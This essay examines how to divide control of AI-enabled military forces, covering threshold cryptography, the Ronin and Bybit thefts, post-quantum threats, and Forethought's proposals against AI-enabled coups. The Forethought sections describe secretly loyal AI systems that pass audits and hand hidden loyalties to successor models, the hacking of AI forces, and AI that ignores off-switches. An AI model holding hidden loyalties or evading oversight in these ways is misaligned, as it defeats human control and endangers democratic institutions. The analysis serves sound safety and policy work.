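Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, would regard this anonymity as an advantage in a decision to launch a nuclear missile, because those who approve the launch bear a heavy moral burden. In their model, an action benefits everyone it affects, but only those who approve it bear the burden of taking part. An official may therefore want an attack to go ahead but prefer that others sign. Anonymity might make officials more willing to sign, but it would also keep voters and courts from learning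 who had approved an unlawful order. Separate signatures are the better choice for a system meant to reproduce a constitutional check.

### Why a flat threshold does not divide power

Desmedt and Slinko describe secret sharing as a possible power-sharing agreement. Their nuclear example is the Soviet Union, where they say any two of three top officials had to activate their briefcases. They also point out that a group may benefit when its members refuse to combine their shares, because the action they were asked to approve may be harmful.

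A scheme's access structure is the full list of combinations of key holders that are allowed to authorize an action, and it determines whether the scheme divides power between institutions. Suppose the executive branch has three key holders, the legislature has five, and any five of the eight may approve an attack. The five legislators can then authorize an attack without the executive, while the three executive holders need only two legislators to authorize one.

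Of the 56 possible groups of five, only 30 contain a majority of each branch's holders. Raising the threshold helps, but makes the system easier to block:

| Rule | Fewest executive holders in an approving group | Fewest legislative holders | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 8 | 0 | 2 | any 4 holders |
| Any 6 of 8 | 1 | 3 | any 3 holders |
| Any 7 of 8 | 2 | 4 | any 2 holders |
| 2 of 3 executive and 3 of 5 legislative | 2 | 3 | 2 executive or 3 legislative holders |

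The last rule requires a majority in each branch, as a bill requires a majority in each house. To build it, the dealer splits the secret into two numbers that add up to it, one for each branch. For the secret 11, the dealer could pick 15 at random for the executive, which leaves 13 for the legislature, because 15 + 13 = 28, which becomes 11 after subtracting 17.

The dealer then shares each number separately. The line 15 + 4x gives the three executive holders 2, 6 and 10, and any two of them can recover 15. The legislature's threshold is three, so the dealer uses a curve, 13 + x + x², which gives the five legislative holders 15, 2, 8, 16 and 9. Any three of them can recover 13. The first three, for example, calculate 3 × 15 − 3 × 2 + 8 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17.

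If all five legislators pool their shares, they learn only their branch's number, 13. The executive's number could be anything from 0 to 16, so the secret could also be any of those values. The same is true if the executive holders pool theirs. The two branches can also use their numbers to produce a threshold signature, so that the key is never assembled, even when both approve.

A threshold scheme enforces whatever rule its designers choose about who can sign, including a bad one. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, in a scheme with a threshold of three. The president could then sign alone. A government could likewise let one person authorize the use of an AI force and still truthfully call the arrangement a threshold scheme. The mathematics also cannot ensure that a "legislative" holder really answers to the legislature.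 That depends on who appoints the holders, who can dismiss them and who issues a new share when one of them leaves.

### The internet's root key

Since 2010, a rule much like the two-branch one has protected part of the internet's address system. When a computer looks up a website's address, a chain of digital signatures can confirm that the answer is genuine. The chain begins with one key, which the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages. Anyone able to misuse that key could, in principle, make false addresses appear genuine anywhere in the signed part of the system.

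ICANN first used the key at a ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, on 16 June 2010. It now normally holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between Culpeper and El Segundo, California. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices in a safe. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, who hold the metal keys to deposit boxes containing smart cards. At least three of the seven cards must be present to activate a device. The volunteers cannot reach the key without ICANN's staff, who control the building and the safes, and the staff should not be able to activate it without the volunteers. Seven other volunteers hold shares that protect an encrypted backup, and five of these volunteers are needed to restore the key from it. ICANN films the ceremonies and publishes the recordings.

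Each device contains the whole key, and the cards only give permission to use it, so this is not a threshold signature. The arrangement has nevertheless worked for more than sixteen years without a known misuse of the key.

In February 2020 a safe in El Segundo would not open, and the ceremony had to wait several days for a locksmith. In April the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, so some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video while the staff carried out the ceremony on 23 April. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, to avoid repeating the exercise soon.

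The change was open and the volunteers agreed to it, but for a time one organisation held both halves of the control. An emergency would put the same pressure on the key holders of an AI force, and they would have far less time than ICANN, which could wait for a locksmith because it prepares its signatures months in advance.

### Ronin: one firm with most of the keys

On 23 March 2022 thieves took about $620 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a payment network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. Nine computers called validators each held a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them, so in theory a thief had to compromise five separate parties.

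The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a nominally separate organisation. In November 2021 Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf because the network was struggling with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Thieves who broke into Sky Mavis's systems obtained its four keys and used the permission to get a fifth signature. The FBI later identified them as North Korean state hackers.

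Nobody at the company noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that they could not withdraw money. Sky Mavis then raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, which made theft harder but meant that losing any two keys would stop withdrawals. It also began adding validators run by others, which addressed the cause more directly.

Ronin failed because one firm controlled most of the keys needed for approval, even though the signatures were valid and the software counted them correctly. An approval system for an AI force would have the same flaw if the legislature's key holders used computers maintained by the defense department, or if Congress lent the executive a key during a crisis and forgot to take it back.

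### Bybit: the right signers and the wrong transaction

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 was more than twice as large, at about $1.5 billion, and the thieves did not need to steal any of Bybit's keys. Bybit kept part of its customers' money in an account where several authorized people had to approve every transfer. That day the signers, ending with the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what appeared on their screens to be a routine transfer to another Bybit account.

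The transaction they actually signed gave control of the account to the thieves, whom the FBI again linked to North Korea. The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the approval software, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The separate hardware devices that held the signers' keys received the true transaction but displayed it as code that was hard for a person to interpret.

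Every signature was genuine, and each signer meant to approve something. More signers would have added little protection, because they all relied on the same altered page. This was a common-cause failure produced by deception, and it resembles the 1979 false warning of a Soviet attack.

If an AI force acts on signed orders, the key holders in each branch would need to read the order on equipment that the other branch does not supply. The wording would also need to be precise enough to show what the machines will do.

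### A lost key at the cryptologists' association

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the inventors of these methods, had the opposite problem in 2025. Its members voted online for three directors and four officers, according to NDTV. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result.

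The association required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or learn the result. Then one trustee "irretrievably lost their private key", according to an IACR announcement reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). The ballots were intact and the other two trustees were willing to help, but nobody could count the votes. The IACR annulled the election on 21 November and began a new one.

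Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies the trustee as Moti Yung, a prominent cryptographer. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association adopted written procedures for handling keys and lowered the threshold to two of three.

As heise online's *WTF* points out, the association had treated collusion as a much greater danger than locking itself out. With the new threshold, it can survive the loss of one key, but two dishonest trustees can now decrypt the votes, which is the same trade-off as in the always/never problem. The association's loss was mild because it could hold the election again. A government whose AI force would not respond during an invasion might not have a second chance, and would be tempted to keep a spare key that bypassed the rule.

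### What rests on unproved assumptions

None of these failures came from broken mathematics. The future security of the mathematics depends on whether it is used to share a secret or to sign an order.

Shamir's scheme hides the secret from anyone with too few shares, however much computing power they have. Those shares are equally consistent with every possible secret, so an attacker who tried them all could not recognise the right one. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. No advance in mathematics or computing will weaken it, but it does not prevent someone from stealing shares from their holders.

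A digital signature cannot have this kind of security. Anyone with the public key can test whether a signature is valid, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passed. Signatures are safe only if forging one takes an impractical amount of computation. Nobody has proved this for any of the schemes in use, but cryptographers believe it because many capable people have tried to break the schemes and failed.

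Threshold signatures depend on the same belief. Shamir's method hides the key from any group that is too small, but an attacker who can forge the signature does not need the key holders. Requiring more holders does not help, because if eight officials sign with the same algorithm, anyone who breaks it can forge all eight approvals.

Cryptographers worry about two threats. The first is a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built but which could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most widely used kinds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements. The second threat is that someone finds a better method of attack, as AI systems began to do in 2026.

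In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. For the next size up, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, still far too many to be practical. Claude developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. No system in use relied on HAWK, but human experts had been studying it.

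### The discoveries of November and December 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the security of these systems depends on how hard it is to find certain points in it. The standards include ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them efficient but may help an attacker.

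One paper gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. For a lattice of a fixed type and size n, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, far more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. Martin (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice systems.

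The algorithm does not break the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined it before publication. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need. One reason is that the algorithm's advantage appears only as n grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength in another way. The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten practical systems. NIST (2026) assessed the results and announced on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards.

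A more serious warning came on 2 December, when three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks, including military ones, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. An executive order in June had given agencies until 2031 to switch to post-quantum signatures on their most important systems.

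Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" rather than reach ordinary criminals. The threat still matters for military systems, because their likely attackers are foreign states.

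On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. The NSA told organisations to look for several types of algorithm that are not on its approved lists, including common 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" and that RSA might serve as a stopgap. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that an algorithm's absence from the NSA's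 lists does not mean it is insecure, because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad kind. In its guidance, the NSA does not claim that any of the algorithms it told organisations to look for is broken.

If Valsorda is right, threshold signatures would be affected more than most systems, because the mature ones use elliptic curves. Porechna, who works for a company that builds security systems for digital assets, explains that post-quantum threshold signatures are not ready. Threshold versions of lattice signatures are still being researched, and the standard hash-based signatures, another post-quantum type, are hard to adapt for efficient threshold signing.

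Porechna proposes separating the two jobs. Each key holder would sign with an ordinary post-quantum signature, and the group would also use Shamir shares to compute a one-time "seal" on the order. The seal has the form k₁x + k₂, where x is a number derived from the order and k₁ and k₂ are shared secrets that the group never reuses. A thief who stole or forged every holder's signature still could not produce the seal without enough shares. The holders would have to prepare and protect a supply of shares in advance. The method would not have helped Bybit, because the signers who approved the false transaction would have sealed it too.

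For an AI force, counting ordinary signatures from each branch is simpler and can use post-quantum algorithms now, but it requires trusting the software that counts them. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. If the rule requires both branches, the executive could sign with one kind of algorithm and the legislature with another, so an attacker would have to break both to forge a complete approval. Under the flat 5-of-8 rule, breaking the legislature's algorithm alone would be enough.

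CIRG also advises designing systems so that their operators can replace an algorithm quickly, since a weapon may stay in service for decades, much longer than anyone can now vouch for a signature scheme. Issuing new keys to the officials is not enough because, as Valsorda notes, a system that checks signatures is safe only once it no longer accepts any vulnerable key. A machine that missed the update would still carry out a forged order.

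## The 2025 proposal for several approvers of AI military orders

Before software can count approvals, someone must decide who gives them and which orders need them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar address this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought paper that warns leaders might stop needing soldiers' cooperation. Most of the paper explains how a small group could use AI to seize a country. They cover designs for dividing military command in two short paragraphs of an appendix, and admit to "significant uncertainty about which specific rules would be most effective".

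### Four routes to a coup

The most straightforward route to a coup is a command structure in which every machine obeys one person, who then orders the machines to seize power. Forethought expects armies to recognise this danger but suggests three reasons why they might build such a force anyway. A head of state who already commands the military can reasonably argue that its machines should obey the head of state too. Engineers may struggle to specify when a machine should refuse an order, and settle for obedience. In a war, or when one seems close, a government may decide that a badly designed force is better than none.

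Another route is a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve someone outside the chain of command. The system passes its tests and obeys its officers until that person calls on it. Forethought thinks an executive of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one, and the executive wouldn't need access to any weapons. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a system could pass its secret loyalty on through several generations, until defence contractors used one of its descendants to design military machines. The army would then be inspecting those machines long after the original tampering.

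A plotter could also hack honestly built machines, disabling some and taking control of others. This would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons, because it might have given them all the same software, with the same flaws. In Forethought's example, a president keeps the best hacking tools within a small circle and uses them against the country's own army when the legislature resists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on work by the same authors, adds that hacking would particularly attract foreign enemies, because it could let them take control of a force as well as disable it.

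The remaining route is to build a new force in secret. Until now this has been nearly impossible, because raising an army takes thousands of people and many months. If AI could design the weapons and run the factories, a handful of people might be able to do it. A head of state could abuse military procurement to create a personal guard, or a robot manufacturer could switch its factories to making armed drones.

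None of these plots requires control of the whole military. Small groups have carried out successful coups because nobody stopped them. According to figures Forethought takes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

### Two ways to divide command

Forethought wants to ensure that no one person controls enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and sketches two ways of doing so.

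One option is to keep the ordinary military hierarchy and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. A general could then use a large force only by going through many human subordinates. Suppose a plotter needs 1,000 drones and each officer commands 50. The plotter must win over 20 officers. If each of them independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, all 20 will comply only about 12% of the time. With 200 drones per officer, the plotter needs just five officers, and all five will comply about 59% of the time. Real plotters would do better, because they choose whom to ask and can replace officers they distrust. Still, a plotter's chances depend heavily on the number of machines per officer, and any later commander who wanted a cheaper or faster force would be tempted to raise that number.

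The other design lets large groups of machines act together, but several people must approve an order before it takes effect. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. This is multi-party authorization, and it may also be concurrent approval, depending on who the approvers are. Forethought says only that they might be "multiple high-ranking officials". If the president can dismiss them all, the design has the same weakness as certification by two members of the cabinet.

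Forethought suggests a possible remedy in a footnote about managing a single national AI project, where it proposes that the legislature might have to approve the appointment and removal of the project's top officials. The same requirement would make the approvers of military orders far more independent, although a president could challenge it as an intrusion on control of the executive branch.

Requiring more approvers for higher-stakes orders is sensible, since a committee couldn't meet to approve every target. But someone has to judge how large a change is. A commander who wanted to move a force from the border to the capital might order three modest redeployments, each small enough to need only one or two approvals.

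The court's veto also needs a rule about timing. If orders have to wait for a judge, the force may be useless in an emergency. If they take effect unless a judge objects, a slow or timid court will let every order through, much as a deadlocked Senate lets a war continue under the War Powers Resolution. Forethought does not choose between these rules.

### What an approval rule would and would not stop

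An approval rule is meant to stop one person from commanding an AI force alone. If a president orders the force to surround the legislature without the other required approvals, the machines stay where they are. To move them, the president would have to persuade, deceive or replace the other approvers. Plotters have always had to do this with officers and soldiers, but a president might now face only five approvers instead of thousands of troops. The rule therefore restores part of the protection that human troops provided, and how much depends on how hard those five people are to corrupt or remove.

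Forethought notes that a leader who cannot make AI forces join a coup may still be able to keep them from stopping one, and an approval rule could help such a leader. If an AI force needs approval from the president, the legislature and a court, a president who sends a few hundred loyal police officers to arrest the legislators can keep the force idle by withholding approval. An idle force is usually the safe outcome, but the plotters in Dahomey and Ghana only needed the rest of the army to stay idle.

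A secretly loyal AI would not wait for a valid order. An approval rule could restrain it only if the lock enforcing the rule were separate from the AI and had no disloyal designers. Disloyalty is hard to find in advance. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box audits of deliberately disloyal test models mostly missed the disloyalty, even when the auditors knew whom the models served. Checks of the training data did better. This supports Forethought's request that AI companies give auditors the training data and code as well as the finished system.

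Hackers who can rewrite the software that checks signatures can also defeat the rule, without collecting any of the valid signatures that the thieves who robbed the Ronin network needed, which numbered five. Forethought proposes using the most powerful AI hacking tools for defence first, under close supervision, to find and repair flaws in military systems before anyone exploits them.

A secretly built army would not have the government's lock. Forethought proposes that both the executive and the legislature oversee advanced weapons research, and that inspectors judge a factory by what it could produce, regardless of what its owner intends to make.

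Forethought's list of rules links divided control only to the danger of one-person command. But that danger may deserve the most attention, because the other three routes require hidden technical work or better AI than anyone else has, while a head of state can openly ask for an obedient army and give patriotic reasons for it.

### A ban at home, several suppliers and an off-switch

Forethought proposes other measures alongside the approval rule. It suggests, "more speculatively", that governments could ban autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. The weapons could operate abroad, but at home they could be used only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising.

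This would leave humans able to refuse orders where their refusal is most likely to be needed to stop a coup. The country would have to maintain a human army large enough for the job, however cheap machines became. The ban would protect against plotters who control the AI force, but it would also remove a possible defence against other plotters, because the force could not fire on citizens carrying out a coup. Forethought warns that the ban could have dangerous unforeseen exceptions. For example, a leader might describe protesters as foreign agents.

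To limit secret loyalties, Forethought proposes that several companies supply the weapons, so that no single disloyal supplier could provide enough of them for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers. Otherwise, five contractors might all use the same compromised system to design their drones, and buying from five companies would give no protection. Bybit had the same kind of common-cause failure when several signers relied on one altered screen.

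Each weapon would also have a remote off-switch under human control. The switch would be a fixed mechanism that does not rely on the AI to interpret a command, because a disloyal or malfunctioning AI might ignore it. Forethought does not specify who would hold the switch. If only the president had it, a president staging a coup could turn off the units most likely to resist. Alternatively, any one of several people could be allowed to stop the force, even though several must agree to start it. This would make a coup easier to stop, but an enemy would need to bribe or capture only one of them to disarm the country.

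Forethought considers testing perhaps the most important measure. Before any army deployed the machines, many independent groups would test them in a very wide range of situations, looking for cases where the rules fail.

The 2025 proposal concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It argues that they would still help, partly because many potential usurpers are opportunists. Someone who would use an obedient army to stay in office might never bother to dismantle five safeguards to get one. Openly removing a safeguard also warns others. This is a reasonable argument for measures that a determined leader could defeat, but the warning helps only if someone is able to act on it.

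### Evidence from rival security forces

Rulers who fear a coup have long divided their armed forces, for example by setting up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia alongside the army. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin stresses that these forces must report to the government independently of the military chain of command.

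To test whether counterbalancing works, De Bruin (2021) assembled data on 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, including data on rulers who fell. De Bruin (2021) points out in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, so they could not show whether counterbalancing had saved them.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced the military with rival armed forces. These forces might foil a coup because plotters cannot easily coordinate with them, or because their members choose to resist. Sixteen case studies pointed mainly to resistance. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's later book, explains that members of a rival force have a personal reason to fight for the old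 government because they expect a new military government to demote or disband them.

However, counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin attributes this to anger within the regular army. According to The Strategy Bridge, she could not rule out the alternative explanation that rulers create new forces when they already have reason to expect a coup. The increase appeared after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but De Bruin found no statistically significant increase after they created presidential guards or militarised police.

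Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but the risk is higher when a rival armed force can fight back. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, studied the years 1975 to 1999 and found that dividing the military reduced coup attempts until there were about two equally strong organisations. Further division could raise the risk again. They found no comparably strong evidence that division affected whether attempts succeeded. De Bruin found nearly the reverse, an effect on success but no reduction in attempts. Her data cover a longer period, and Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg calls her book the most comprehensive account of the subject to date. But the disagreement is a reason not to treat either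 result as settled.

These findings may not fully apply to Forethought's small groups of machines, which are not rival forces by De Bruin's definition because every officer still belongs to one chain of command. The proposal would be a closer match if it put some of the machines under a separate authority, as the Framers did with the militia when they left its officers to the states. The resistance De Bruin observed also came from people who feared for their positions. Machines have no careers to lose, so only their commanders could have this motive, and an AI force has few commanders. The resentment that may provoke coups would presumably shrink for the same reason. But the danger of civil war might grow, because machines that obey rival commanders would fire on each other without the reluctance soldiers often feel about firing on their countrymen.

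More basically, De Bruin studied how rulers protect themselves from their armies, while the coup leader Forethought fears most is often the ruler. De Bruin warns that the book is about traditional military coups rather than self-coups, in which leaders seize more power than the law gives them. It also concentrates on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. A separate AI guard that reported to the president might well defeat a general's coup, as the evidence on rival forces suggests, but also make a president's own coup much easier.

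### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Forethought would also train military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it. Legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop this idea further in *Law-Following AI*, where they propose that designers build AI agents to obey human laws. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe said they want to avoid "AI henchmen", agents that are perfectly loyal to their users and willing to break the law on request.

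O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan base their proposal on the law that governs human agents, such as employees who act for an employer. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, explains that this law assumes agents have their own duty to obey the law. An employer who sends an employee to commit a crime still faces the consequences, and the employee can be punished too. An AI agent without such a duty would let its user commit crimes through it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any government power.

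Refusal training could stop a crime that all the key holders approve, which an approval rule cannot. It would do less to stop a lawful but disastrous order. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can leave room for that kind of disobedience. A machine trained only to obey the law might not, because Petrov departed from procedure on his own judgment of the facts. The paper also suggests that rival countries might each insist that the other keep humans in control of its forces, because an enemy's fully autonomous army could be more dangerous than an enemy's generals.

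The law is often unclear about which orders a soldier should refuse. According to an article in Lawfare, orders are rarely unlawful on their face, and courts have decided so few cases that only the easiest questions have firm answers. Engineers would have to decide how doubtful an order's legality must be before a machine refuses it. If they copied the standard for soldiers, the machine would presume that orders are lawful.

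Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) argues that American law does not let soldiers refuse an order on the ground that it violates the constitutional requirement that certain military decisions be made collectively. A machine held to the same standard would fight a war that Congress had not authorized. Its designers could give it a stricter standard, but they would then have to program an answer to a dispute that presidents, Congress and the courts have left open.

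Forethought considers three ways for a machine to handle an unclear rule and finds a danger in each:

- The machine could follow what the rule's author meant, but the author might have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
- It could predict how an official committee or a court would interpret the rule. Machines that deferred completely to such a body would then let that body stage a coup.
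- It could judge for itself what the text reasonably means, in which case somebody might find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously.

Giving a court a veto over military orders is safer than training the machines to accept whatever the court says the law is. Judges who can only block orders cannot use the machines to take power for themselves, although they could leave the country undefended.

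Some existing laws are also hard to apply to AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on intent, which has no straightforward equivalent in an AI system, and that some acts are harmless when done by a person but harmful when done by AI systems at enormous speed and scale. O'Keefe and colleagues called their article "only a first step". A year later, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) were still cautious, calling law-following AI a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

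### Limits that a supplier sets

Forethought hoped that contracts would make some protections harder to remove, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. A dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic soon tested this, escalating in February 2026 (Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*). The Pentagon then tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge blocked it on 26 March (Bechrakis, 2026, *Code of War*). A government that cannot change a contract can therefore still try to punish the supplier. It can also look for another supplier with fewer objections.

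Some people think a supplier should have no such influence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats limits set by a company as a threat to the state's authority. It proposes a layered system in which the armed forces can replace one AI model with another, while the state controls the rules, the records and the final authorization of any action.

The objection is a serious one in a democracy, because nobody elected the company's executives. A supplier that can switch off an army's software has a kind of veto, and Forethought regards such executives as the people most likely to plant secret loyalties. Being able to replace a suspect model would also reduce that danger. But giving final authority to "the state" does not settle who in the state may use it. If the president alone holds it, removing the company's veto still leaves the one-person command that Forethought set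 out to prevent.

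## Building the approval rule into autonomous weapons

Engineers have to build machines that will not act without approval from whoever holds final authority over the AI force. Nuclear engineers had a simpler version of this problem. A warhead does its damage in a single event, so they could put a lock deep inside it, on a path that every detonation must take.

An AI force has no single function that can be locked to prevent misuse. It may consist of thousands of machines that patrol, follow vehicles, jam radios and block roads, and only occasionally fire. Locking their weapons would not stop them from surrounding a parliament, and locking their motors could make aircraft crash. What counts as "safe" also depends on what the machine is doing. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) treats an armed weapon as unsafe in storage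 but safe when engaging a target.

Orders to an AI force also need interpretation, unlike a launch code, which only has to match. A machine ordered to keep armed groups away from a dam has to work out who is armed and how far away they must stay. An enemy may jam its radio link before anyone can correct a mistake. A software update can also change how the machine carries out the same order.

The Pentagon's safety guide already recommends a safeguard similar to a two-key system. A weapon should fire only after it receives at least two separate messages in the right order, one to arm it and one to fire it. Each message must result from a separate action, so a single slip or electrical fault cannot fire the weapon. But one controller sends both messages, and that controller may be software.

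The guide also tells designers to "prevent dual control", so that each machine takes commands from only one authorized controller at a time. This is sensible, because two controllers might steer the same drone in opposite directions. It seems to rule out concurrent approval, but designers can allow both by separating permission from command. Two authorities would sign the permission, and one commander would direct the force within the limits of that permission.

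### A 2017 protocol for two decision-makers

Researchers at Canada's defence research agency, Laval University and a Romanian university have designed a way to send a military order that needs two decision-makers (Fattahi, Mejri and colleagues, 2017, *Cryptographic Protocol for Multipart Missions Involving Two Independent and Distributed Decision Levels*). The operational decision-maker chooses the target, and usually represents both political and military officials at a distant command centre. The logistic decision-maker chooses the aircraft and the runway. The executor, such as a pilot, carries out the mission.

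Each party has a private key for signing messages and a public key that the others use to encrypt messages to that party. They exchange seven messages:

1. The pilot tells the operational decision-maker that they are available, and includes a fresh random number.
2. The operational decision-maker tells the logistic decision-maker that this pilot will fly a mission, and adds a second random number.
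3. The logistic decision-maker sends the second number back, which proves that the message arrived.
4. The operational decision-maker tells the pilot to expect instructions from the logistic decision-maker.
5. The operational decision-maker sends the logistic decision-maker the target, encrypted so that only the pilot can read it.
6. The logistic decision-maker adds a signed logistic order and sends both to the pilot.
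7. The pilot signs an acknowledgement of the logistic order.

Fattahi and colleagues maintain that the protocol keeps the orders secret, proves who sent each message and stops anyone from later denying what they did. They say it also resists man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder passes off an intercepted message as genuine. The random numbers tie all the messages to one mission, and every message has a different layout, so an old or misplaced message is easy to recognise.

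The paper leaves a formal proof of these claims to later work. It also does not examine whether the protocol stays secure when other protocols use the same keys, or extend it to more than two decision-makers. The claim about denial looks too strong, because in the fifth message the operational decision-maker signs the parties' names and the random numbers but not the target. The signature therefore could not settle a later dispute about which target the order named.

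The protocol divides the work of a mission more than the authority over it. The logistic decision-maker can stop a mission by withholding an aircraft, but forwards the target without being able to read it. Fattahi and colleagues hid the target deliberately, because a leak could ruin the mission. A legislature's key holder in the same position would have a veto but no information to base it on. The protocol also allows a decision-maker to be "an intelligent software application", so two programs could together approve a strike.

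### One strike every 86 seconds

Any procedure that handles one target at a time has to keep up with the pace of a war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. They were helped by the Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software that uses AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites The Washington Post for the figure of 1,000. That rate is one target every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 after a month, or about one every three minutes and 20 seconds.

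Suppose an official needs ten minutes to review a target. At 1,000 targets a day, each authority would need seven officials on duty at all times, or 21 working eight-hour shifts. A legislature could hire that many staff, but each would decide dozens of cases a day, with little chance to consult the politicians they worked for. Attacks also come in waves, so each authority would need many more reviewers during the busiest hours.

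The arithmetic is less of an obstacle for fixed targets such as air bases, which officials can review before a planned attack. It is the greatest obstacle for targets that move or first appear during the fighting. Maven helps people choose targets, and a force that selected and attacked targets by itself could work even faster.

If several authorities had to approve every strike, the fighting would slow greatly. To avoid this, they would have to approve missions or classes of action instead. A mission authorization is a signed order that lets an AI force act within stated limits of purpose, area, time and weapons.

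Besides being faster, approval at this level would let a legislature consider, before approving a mission, whether more strikes will win the war. An official with 86 seconds for each target would not have time to do so. AI targeting systems do not address the question either. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that militaries use them mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

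In exchange, the approvers give up their say over particular targets. They might authorize attacks on missile launchers, and the commander or the software would then decide whether a particular truck was a launcher. The more general the description of the targets, the more of these decisions the commander or the software makes without approval.

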